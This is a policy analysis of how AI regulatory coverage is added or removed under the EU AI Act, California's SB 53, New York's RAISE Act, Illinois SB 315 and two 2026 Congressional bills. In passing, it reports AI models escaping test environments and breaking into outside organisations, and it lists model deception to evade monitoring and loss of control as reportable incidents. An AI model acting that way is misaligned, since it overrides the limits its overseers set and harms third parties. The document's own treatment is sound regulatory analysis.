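The standard of proof is the same for widening and narrowing the exemptions, but the Commission has to prove different things. To widen them, it needs evidence that some harmless systems exist, which should be fairly easy to find because almost any category of software includes a few. Such evidence doesn't show that a new exemption would let through only harmless systems, so the main protection against a badly drafted exemption is Article 6(8). The Commission must narrow the exemptions once it has the evidence for doing so, but it can choose whether to widen them even when the evidence is sufficient. Article 7, by contrast, never obliges the Commission to add a dangerous use to Annex III.

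### How a large model gets onto the list

The other list concerns general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from models with an equivalent impact. Its examples include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and losing control of an autonomous model.

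A model meets the listing criterion if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The criterion is relative, so a model can stop meeting it because competitors have released better ones, even though it may still be just as useful to somebody trying to build a weapon. Section 313 has no such relative test.

*Article 51* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, creates a rebuttable presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53.

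The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company that plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, for example, to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers book computing power well ahead, so the two weeks may start before training does. The notification gives the estimated number of operations and explains how the company calculated it. One reason for requiring early notice, according to recital 112 of the Act as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, is that the necessary safety measures may be harder to put in place once a developer has released an open-source model.

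The company may send a rebuttal with its notification. It must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "exceptionally" and because of "its specific characteristics", does not present systemic risks. If the arguments are insufficient, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the systemic-risk class. The company therefore bears the burden of proof. Legislators seem to have expected few rebuttals to succeed, since they included the word "exceptionally".

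Article 52 does not explain what counts as sufficient. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set out its interpretation, which is not legally binding but will guide enforcement. The Commission expects a company to send benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and recommends adding details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a company that used 1.1 × 10^25 operations should find it easier to rebut the presumption than one that used 9 × 10^25.

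In the Commission's view, a company cannot rebut its model's listing by pointing to safeguards, such as refusals of dangerous requests, though it can count them towards its separate duty to reduce risk. The chemical industry's argument about exposure similarly failed under two of the three criteria in section 313. The Commission's approach seems sensible for a list meant to identify capable models, because users may find ways round refusals, and thieves who steal the weights can remove them.

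The timing is harder to defend. A company has to send its arguments when it notifies the Commission, and at that point it may have only a forecast. If it waits until it has tested the finished model, it may miss the two-week deadline. Proving that a model lacks a capability is difficult even when the model is finished, as a later section explains.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, and the company must comply with all the systemic-risk duties while it waits. Delay therefore keeps the duties in place, the opposite of its effect in the hydrogen sulfide case.

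Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission sends the company a draft decision and lets it respond. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties end as soon as it informs the company. But the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision if it learns that the information was incomplete or misleading.

A company with a large but narrow model has a simpler argument. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess is not a general-purpose model, so the systemic-risk rules do not apply, and the company does not have to show that the model is weaker than its rivals.

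### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also list a model individually, even if it is below the threshold, but it must show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This partly addresses the problem, described earlier, of capable models that are too small to trigger a duty.

The criteria are in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. The Commission has to consider the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the size and quality of the training data, the computation used, the types of input and output, benchmark results, the number of registered end-users, and the model's reach among businesses. Benchmark results include how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use. Annex XIII sets no pass mark or weights,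 so the Commission has to reach an overall judgement.

Under Annex XIII, the law also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This settles only one of the seven criteria, and the Commission still has to justify the designation as a whole. But popularity can help put a model on the list even if the model is no more dangerous than less popular ones.

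The presumption and designation can lead to different results for very similar models. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, the first with 1.1 × 10^25 operations and the second with 0.9 × 10^25, and tests cannot establish whether either matches the most advanced models. The first is listed because its developer cannot prove that it lacks high-impact capabilities, while the second stays off the list because the Commission cannot prove that it has them. The first developer's duties begin when its model meets the listing criterion, whereas the developer of a designated model has duties only once the Commission informs it of the decision.

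The Commission can start a designation itself or respond to an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that the panel has 60 members and that its work includes classifying models. The Commission appointed the members in June 2026, ten months after developers' duties began, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By late November the panel had contributed to questions officials sent OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke out of their test environments. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model by then.

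The Commission may also designate a model above the threshold if the developer fails to notify the Commission of it. The developer's duties then date back to when the model met the criterion, and the Commission may fine the developer for the missing notification.

### Getting a model off the list

Under Article 52(5), the developer of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess it, but not until six months after the designation. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps it on the list, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

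For example, if the Commission designates a model on 1 March 2027, the developer can first apply on 1 September. If the Commission rejects the application three months later, the developer can next apply on 1 June 2028. The wait prevents developers from overwhelming officials with repeated requests, but it is long compared with the commercial life of many models, and the developer may well have replaced the model before it can apply again.

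The requirement for new reasons also limits what a developer can argue. It could point out that it now has fewer business users or that newer models have overtaken its own. If it thinks the Commission was wrong on the original evidence, it has to go to the EU courts, normally within two months. It is harder to say whether a better test invented after the designation counts as a new reason, because the model itself has not changed. But the test provides new evidence about the model, and it would be unreasonable to make the Commission ignore it.

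This route is written only for models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. Article 52 has no equivalent for models listed because of the presumption or because their developers failed to notify the Commission. A developer can rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but the Act gives it no right to a later hearing.

Suppose a company trained a model in 2025 with 2 × 10^25 operations and did not attempt a rebuttal because the model was then close to the best available. By 2028, dozens of models might be much better, and the company would have three years of test results and usage records. The model would no longer meet the definition of high-impact capabilities, but the company could not use the reassessment procedure, and it would be too late to send a rebuttal. The company could write to the Commission anyway, hope for a higher threshold, or withdraw the model from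 the EU market.

The lack of a way for presumed models to leave the class looks more like a gap in the drafting than a deliberate choice. Legislators defined the class by comparing each model with the best available, so they must have expected models to drop out as they aged. Developers of presumed models have already had a chance to object, while designation can come as a surprise, and one could defend treating the two kinds of model differently on those grounds. However, that chance is a developer's only formal hearing, and it comes when the developer knows least about the model.

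Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no date for the first version. The Commission does not appear to have published the list by early December 2026, and no developer is publicly known to have rebutted the presumption. Some may have done so privately, since developers send their notifications through a confidential platform. A complete public list would make successful rebuttals easier to detect, because a model widely believed to exceed 10^25 operations would be missing from it. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how strict the Commission is, and a company considering a rebuttal cannot learn from earlier cases.

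### Changing the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" so that it reflects the state of the art. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, and Article 52(4) separately lets it update the criteria in Annex XIII. None of these powers has a stricter test for loosening the rules than for tightening them.

As of 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The figure dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed it within months. For a decision, the Commission can draw on six reports it has published by outside experts on how to classify models, one of them about training-compute thresholds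 (European Commission, 2025).

Which way the threshold should move is less obvious. At the slowest rate that Barnett gives, the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, or by a factor of about 16 over two and a half years. A model as capable as one trained with 10^25 operations in late 2023 might have needed only about 6 × 10^23 by spring 2026. The Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capabilities, but raise it to keep covering only the most advanced models, because developers now use far more computation for their best ones.

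The Act's wording gives some support to both lowering and raising the threshold. Article 51(3) mentions algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons for an update, which points towards a lower figure. But the threshold is a proxy for high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the best models, so there is also a case for raising it as those models improve. This relative definition is a poor guide for a legislature that cares mainly about whether a model can help with a weapon, because that help is no less dangerous once a better model appears.

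Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption for the roughly fifteen models that CSIS placed between the current threshold and 10^26. The listing criterion would stay the same, so any of those models that still matched the most advanced ones would in principle belong on the list. In practice, the Commission would have to justify listing each one, whereas today the developer has to argue against it. The Commission could shift the burden of proof in this way without showing that any of the models is safe, but to delete a use from Annex III, it has to find that the use no longer poses any significant risk.

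Critics of the current threshold fear that it makes the Commission spend time on unremarkable models and burdens developers who are well behind the leaders. Bertuzzi notes, however, that companies want predictable law. A developer that plans a training run months ahead needs to know whether the finished model will be on the list. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has defended the Act more generally. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report from October, she argued that it can keep up with the technology because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and the Commission can draw on the scientific panel. That is a fair answer to the worry that models change after release, but it does not show that 10^25 is still the right figure.

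The Commission could also soften the effect of an outdated threshold by asking less of an ageing model's developer in their regular discussions. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes such discussions as its preferred first step, before it demands changes or imposes fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But any such leniency would depend on the officials involved, and the developer would still be on the list.

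### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation changed when the high-risk rules start and which systems they cover. It left Articles 7, 51 and 52 and Annexes III and XIII unchanged, so the original tests for adding and removing uses and models still apply.

The main change postpones the start of the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 7 belongs to the same part of the Act, so on a literal reading the Commission cannot use it to change the list until then. That reading is open to dispute, because the article on delegated acts gives the Commission its power from August 2024.

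In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had publicly asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. The legislators accepted part of the complaint, explaining that the technical standards companies needed were late, that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities, and that compliance was more burdensome than expected. None of these reasons concerns how dangerous the listed uses are. As with hydrogen sulfide, the entries stay on the list while the duties are suspended, and nobody has to show that the removal criterion is met.

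The delay could permanently exempt some systems. The high-risk rules apply to a system sold before the new starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling a job-applicant ranking system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Critics who already considered the Act too weak have reason to object, since the delay gives companies another sixteen months to put exempt systems on the market. Supporters of the delay can reply that companies could not have complied properly without the missing standards.

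The amendments also reduce the information companies must enter in the EU database when they exempt their own systems. Companies no longer have to give a short summary of their reasons or name the member states where the system is on sale. They must still document their full assessment and show it to authorities on request. In most cases, campaigners will be able to see which of the four conditions a company relies on, but not why it thinks its system qualifies. This makes it harder for them to alert an authority to a weak case.

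Another change affects AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices. The Act can treat this AI as high-risk even if Annex III does not mention it, and one way it can qualify is as a "safety component" of the product. Legislators have now excluded from that definition AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Article 7's removal criterion did not apply to this change because it restricts only the Commission. Parliament and the Council can narrow the high-risk class whenever they agree to amend the Act.

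The new law also includes Annex XIV, a list of codes for the kinds of AI system that independent inspection bodies may assess. The Commission may add or withdraw a code on the same grounds, namely technical progress, advances in knowledge or new scientific evidence. A mistake in these codes would cause administrative trouble, but one in Annex III could leave people without protection from a system that decides whether they get a job or a loan.

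## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California and New York use compute thresholds that only their legislatures can change, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law. In both states, a company can't petition to be exempted, and an agency can't add a company whose model turns out to be dangerous. As late as July 2025, the draft of California's SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General redefine which developers it covered.

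### What triggers a report

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other changes, so a company can cross the threshold by continuing to train its own older model. Under the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a frontier developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

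- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

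Only the deception category can apply before any harm has occurred.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended version that the New York State Senate published has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and covers the same four types of incident. Developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, while California allows 15 days. Both states set a 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers.

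Both laws require all frontier developers to report incidents, but only large developers, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, face civil penalties for failing to report. The duty is therefore hard to enforce against smaller companies.

In New York, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. The office will publish the names of those that have filed. The trade news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the office had opened registration by November 2026.

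Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These audits could give legislators some of the evidence that developers now keep to themselves. But an audit that only checks whether a company followed its own procedures would show little about what its models can do.

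### How a developer leaves the list

California and New York apply their revenue threshold to a developer's revenue in the previous calendar year. If a large developer's revenue falls to $400 million in 2027, its heavier duties end in 2028 without any application or finding. A developer cannot drop below the compute threshold in the same way, because a company that "has trained" a frontier model remains a frontier developer even if it never trains another and its rivals overtake it.

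Unlike the EU, neither state lets a developer argue that its model is harmless despite its size. In a penalty case, the Attorney General would ordinarily have to prove that the company crossed the thresholds and failed to report an incident. The parties might dispute whether the event qualified as an incident, but they would not need to establish how capable the model was in general.

According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) for a July 2025 hearing, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have let companies leave a model out of their safety protocols if it posed no material catastrophic risk. Companies would have had to publish how they made such exclusions. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups complained that this put the burden on developers to justify each exclusion. The enacted law has no such clause, so a large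 developer's safety framework must cover all its frontier models.

### How California's updating power became advice

The dispute over who should update the thresholds began with SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the bill digest in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, the bill would have required a state agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by January 2027 and every year after that. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to help oversee the rules.

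In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom called adaptability "critical" and warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. The bill already provided for yearly updates, so his objection seems to have been mainly to its focus on size. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by experts he then appointed, recommended that lawmakers provide a way to change the threshold's value and to replace the metric.

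The July draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation each year. The definition had to cover well-resourced developers at the frontier of AI. If the Attorney General concluded that a smaller or less advanced developer posed a substantial catastrophic risk, they could only send the legislature a proposal. The draft therefore made removal easier than addition, because the Attorney General could have dropped a company that had fallen behind its rivals but would have needed a new law to add a small company with a dangerous model.

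The trade groups argued that this power went too far because an official without technical expertise could decide who was subject to the law. They also said it was too narrow because the Attorney General could not act on evidence about smaller developers. They pointed out that nothing obliged the Attorney General to review the evidence every year, and suggested that a legislative committee could do so instead.

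By September the drafters had removed the power. The Department of Technology now sends yearly recommendations to the legislature, which decides whether to act on them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this change among several that the drafters made to answer the bill's opponents. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had no updating procedure, but the amended version requires a yearly report.

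| Law or draft | Who can change which developers it covers | What must happen each year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | A state agency, by regulation | The agency issues updated regulations |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | The Attorney General, by regulation, except to add smaller or less advanced developers | Nothing |
| SB 53 as enacted | The legislature | The Department of Technology makes recommendations |
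| RAISE Act as amended | The legislature | From 2028, the new office reports and may recommend updates |

### Capabilities and incidents that the drafters removed

The July draft also had a separate definition of "dangerous capability", which included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The trade groups objected that existing software tools could already do this. When the drafters merged the definition into "catastrophic risk", they kept cyberattacks only where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that helps a human hacker cause $2 billion in damage would have met the July definition but probably doesn't meet the enacted one. The drafters did not have to show that such help had become less dangerous before narrowing the definition.

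The enacted version of SB 53 also has a narrower definition of reportable incidents than the July draft. Under that draft, developers would have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, as well as a loss of control that damaged property. The committee's amendments would have added a fifth incident, which the enacted law leaves out, for when a model first reached one of its developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. This would have made SB 53 a capability reporting law, although developers could have delayed reports by setting their thresholds high.

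In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations. If nobody was physically injured, these events would not count as a loss of control under the enacted text. They might have counted under the July draft, which covered damage to intangible property. In August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security.

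### What happens to the burden of proof

A legislature doesn't have to meet a standard of proof to change a reporting threshold. It can lower the threshold after one alarming incident, raise it after lobbying, or ignore strong evidence for either change. Suppose tests in 2027 show that a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, while an older model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations cannot. Only the older model's developer would have to report incidents. The Department of Technology could recommend a better definition, but legislators would not have to vote on it or explain why they hadn't. Under the US chemical law, by contrast, the EPA must publish its reasons for refusing a petition.

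Formally, this arrangement treats addition and removal alike. Anyone who wants either change must persuade a majority in both houses and normally the governor. Otherwise, the existing text stays in force.

But the set of developers it covers can change without an amendment. *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, points out that more companies may cross 10^26 operations as computing improves and investment grows. Meanwhile, the efficiency gains described earlier let some capable models stay below the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) gives another example, distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

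The main argument for legislative control is legal certainty. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a defence of SB 53 from the think tank Reason Foundation, praises the two fixed thresholds for giving the law a clear and narrow scope, though it says the definition of a frontier model could be better. A company planning a training run can work out whether the law will apply, and an agency can't change that partway through. Supporters can also argue that elected representatives should decide who must obey a law with penalties of up to $1 million. This is a weaker objection to the July draft than the trade groups' point about technical expertise, because Californians elect their Attorney General.

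The main argument against requiring legislation to update the definitions is delay. SB 53 took almost nine months from its introduction in January 2025 to the governor's signature, and few bills on technical definitions will get as much attention. Agencies can be slow too. BP waited more than ten years for an answer about acetonitrile. Giving the Attorney General an optional power to update the definitions would not have guaranteed faster changes.

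As a compromise, a legislature could let an agency change the threshold by a regulation that expires after two years unless the legislature writes it into law. The agency could respond to new evidence within months, and legislators would still make any lasting decision. Legislators could also require the same evidence for raising the threshold as for lowering it, which the present arrangement can't guarantee.

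### What agencies can still change

New York's new office cannot change the thresholds, but it can add to what developers report. It may consider further reporting requirements if it determines that they will "facilitate safety and transparency", a test it could meet fairly easily. The Act's examples include information about what happened after an incident. The office might also try to require reports of new dangerous capabilities, though a developer could object that the legislature chose four kinds of incident and left capabilities out. The office can't waive any duty in the Act, so it can add to the statutory duties by rule more easily than it can reduce them.

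Both states also let an agency accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The agency must withdraw its approval if the rule stops meeting that condition. The minor list of approved federal rules therefore has a mandatory removal criterion, but neither state's law has a similar one for developers, capabilities or incidents.

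### California's first review and the proposals of 2026

The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. As of August 2026, the entry for them in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing. The Department must consider public comments, thresholds in federal law and international standards, and whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. It must also aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training begins. These criteria favour compute over capability tests.

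The review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law doesn't ask the California Department of Technology to reconsider the four incidents or the capabilities within "catastrophic risk". The Department accepted comments only until the end of May 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, so commenters could not consider the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer.

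Newsom started a separate review in September 2026, when he ordered a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He announced the results on 18 November, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The experts want California to expand incident reporting and to be able to order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that they would also cut the normal deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. None of the recommendations it lists would change the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds.

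Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. A bill on SB 53's timetable would take effect in January 2028, about a year and a half after the break-ins. A two-thirds vote in each house could make it effective immediately.

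## Bills in the US Congress in 2026

California and New York left their agencies almost no power to change who must report. Two bills in Congress, neither of them law, would give federal officials some of that power, but each would mainly let them change the requirements in one direction. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. It would let the commerce secretary add to a list of reportable capabilities, but it does not expressly let the secretary remove those Congress put there. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would let a Commerce Department official raise, but not lower, the thresholds that decide which developers must report.

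### The two lists in Moran's bill

Moran's bill would create two lists, one of the models and developers it covers and one of what they must report. The commerce secretary would have 180 days to write the first list, setting "capability or other thresholds" to identify models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The bill has no fallback threshold, such as 10^26 operations, so if the secretary missed the deadline, the list would be empty and nobody would have to report.

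Congress would write most of the second list itself. Three of its seven items are the capabilities described earlier: helping with cyberattacks, helping with weapons, and automating AI research. Another three cover a model's attempts to escape human control, theft or attempted theft of its weights, and near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm. The seventh is "any other capability, incident, or combination of circumstances" that the secretary adds by rulemaking.

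The test for these additions is loose. The secretary must consider the addition "appropriate", and it must relate to serious harm to national security or public safety. The secretary would not have to show that a new capability "could materially enable" such harm, although the bill uses those words for cyberattacks and weapons. A court could still reject an addition that the secretary failed to justify, but the bill sets no standard of proof.

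The bill sets no criterion for removing a capability from the list. The secretary could issue rules to carry out the law but couldn't use them to remove a capability Congress had listed, because an agency can't use that kind of power to cancel a duty set by statute. The secretary could probably remove capabilities that the secretary had added, because US agencies can normally repeal their own rules by the same procedure they used to make them.

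If software makers were repairing flaws so quickly by 2030 that AI help with cyberattacks rarely mattered, the secretary could issue guidance interpreting "serious risks" narrowly, so that fewer cyber capabilities qualify. Raising the thresholds for covered models would be another option, but developers who were no longer covered would also stop reporting on weapons. Congress would have to amend the law to remove only the cyber category.

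### What a developer would have to know before reporting

The three capabilities have different qualifying words, and so call for different evidence.

| Capability | Main qualifying words | Evidence that would probably require a report |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | "could materially enable or accelerate" attacks on important systems, at a level that could pose serious risks | In a test, the model finds serious flaws in widely used software and combines them into a working attack |
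| Weapons | The same, plus uplift to "actors that would not otherwise possess such capabilities" | Novices get much further with the model than without it |
| AI research | The model, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability" to speed up or automate research materially | The model has already done such research without being asked |

For cyberattacks and weapons, "could" means that nobody needs to have misused the model. "Materially" rules out trivial help, but the bill doesn't quantify it. If novices completed 10% of the laboratory steps without a model, a developer could reasonably call an increase to 12% with one immaterial, but could hardly say the same of an increase to 40%. Developers would have to judge results in between for themselves, unless the secretary's guidelines set a number.

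The weapons category also requires a comparison with what people could do without the model. A developer might have good evidence that its model correctly answers questions about growing viruses but not know whether the answers help anyone, because it has never tested a group without the model. The cyber category doesn't require this comparison, so a test of the model alone would more often be enough.

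The wording on AI research is the strictest because it requires a demonstration, while the other two require only a possibility. The word "unprompted" is also odd, since engineers normally tell a model what to work on. Read literally, it would let a model do a month of research on request without triggering a report. The drafters may have meant only that nobody coached the model through the steps. The developer must also know or reasonably believe that the results could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

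The seven-day deadline starts when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a capability *could* help with an attack, which is a fairly low standard. A developer would probably have to report after the first of the two virus trials described earlier. The bill lets developers report before they have all the facts and requires them to send further material information later, which would include the failed replication.

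But a developer that never ran a trial might have nothing to report. The bill doesn't require tests, and "reasonably believes" most naturally means that the company actually holds the belief. The FRONTIER Act has better wording for incidents. Its 72-hour deadline starts when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", so a company with damning results couldn't wait for its executives to be convinced, though neither wording requires a company to look for the facts.

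Moran's bill would let the secretary demand records, summon witnesses and fine a developer up to $2 million for each day of a violation. These powers would reduce the advantage developers have from holding most of the evidence. Outsiders would gain less, because the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. A university institute could not use them to argue for a new category, the way the Toxics Use Reduction Institute used public data on chemicals.

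The case for such a list is that officials would learn of a dangerous capability before it hurt anyone, whatever the model's size. Developers would probably be more candid because their reports would be confidential and could not be used in lawsuits against them. A developer could object that the seventh item is open-ended and that the word "materially" leaves it unsure whether it would be fined $2 million a day. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a framework by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, that would also make developers report dangerous cyber capabilities and unsafe self-improvement by AI systems.

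### Thresholds that officials can only raise

The FRONTIER Act's criteria start with the size of the model and its developer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the basic threshold as 10^26 training operations, the same as California's. Every developer with a model above that threshold would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report with each new model.

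Heavier duties, such as an annual audit, would apply to "large" developers, which have over $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to continually assess whether their safeguards were adequate. A developer's tier on the first day of each month would depend on its figures for the preceding three years, so a shrinking company could leave the upper tiers without applying to be removed.

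The list of incidents resembles California's but is broader. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 would probably count, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". Discovering a dangerous capability would not count as an incident. Officials might learn of such a capability from the risk assessments that developers must publish with new models, or from large developers' regular summaries of risks from internal use, like those California requires.

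A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending by regulation. At least every two years, the under secretary would have to decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the reasons, but the bill does not mention decreases.

This fits badly with the test the under secretary must apply. Each threshold should be set at the level "best calculated" to cover the developers and models that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't. That test could justify either raising or lowering a threshold. The under secretary must also take account of advances in algorithms, which are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. If the evidence showed that 5 × 10^25 was the right figure, the under secretary could do no more than leave the threshold at 10^26.

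Evidence that small models are dangerous would still make an increase in the threshold harder to justify, and a court might overturn an increase that ignored it. But a mistaken increase could be hard to undo. If the under secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and then learned that models at 3 × 10^26 were dangerous, the under secretary might not be able to repeal the regulation, because repeal would lower the threshold and the bill authorises only increases. The power to make a rule arguably includes the power to withdraw it, at least down to the 10^26 that Congress chose, but a sentence added to the bill would settle the matter.

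The sponsors want the law to cover only a few companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as saying that the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models". As computing gets cheaper, more developers will pass 10^26 operations, including some well behind the leaders, and inflation will push more of them past the dollar thresholds. An official who can raise the thresholds can exempt such companies without waiting for Congress. Smaller developers would also know that no regulation could extend the law to them.

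These are good reasons for allowing increases, but they don't explain why decreases should be impossible. Congress could protect small companies by requiring strong evidence for a decrease, or by making any decrease expire unless Congress approved it.

### A dangerous model below the threshold

Under the FRONTIER Act, a startup that trained its only model with 4 × 10^25 operations would not be a frontier developer and would have no duty to report, even if an outside laboratory then showed that the model could guide novices through growing a dangerous virus. The under secretary could not lower the threshold, and the next two-year review would cover only whether to raise it. The commerce secretary could not use the emergency orders described below either, because they apply only to frontier models. The model would come under the law if the startup trained it further and the total passed 10^26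 operations.

There is one narrow exception. If the secretary had already issued an emergency order against a larger model, the order would normally extend to later models of any size trained largely on that model's outputs. But it would bind only the original developer, people connected with it, and those who knowingly acted with it. It would not apply to a startup that had trained its model independently.

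The states might not be able to fill the gap. The FRONTIER Act would stop them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in incident reporting, and for this purpose it defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no compute threshold. California therefore could not require the startup to report incidents, even though federal law wouldn't require it either.

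Under Moran's bill, the secretary could set a threshold based on capability that covers the startup's model, and require the startup to report within seven days of learning of the laboratory's result. If the existing regulations didn't cover the model, the secretary could change them without a new law, though this could take months.

The two bills would also treat a large but harmless model differently. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^26 operations on a model that proved useless for weapons or cyberattacks. Under Moran's bill, the secretary could set the thresholds to exclude it. The FRONTIER Act has no rebuttal procedure like the EU's, so the under secretary could exempt the model only by raising the threshold for everyone, which would also exempt any dangerous model of the same size.

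### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act puts much more of the burden of proof on the government for stopping a developer than for requiring a report. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same minimums for casualties and damage.

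The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before that, the developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too pressing. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. To replace it with a final order, the secretary would have to give the facts and reasons in a written finding. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time.

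Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March 2028. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by 10 April, and the provisional order expires on 15 April. The secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, so a decision on 10 April would leave five days to issue it. A final order issued on 12 April would expire on 11 July.

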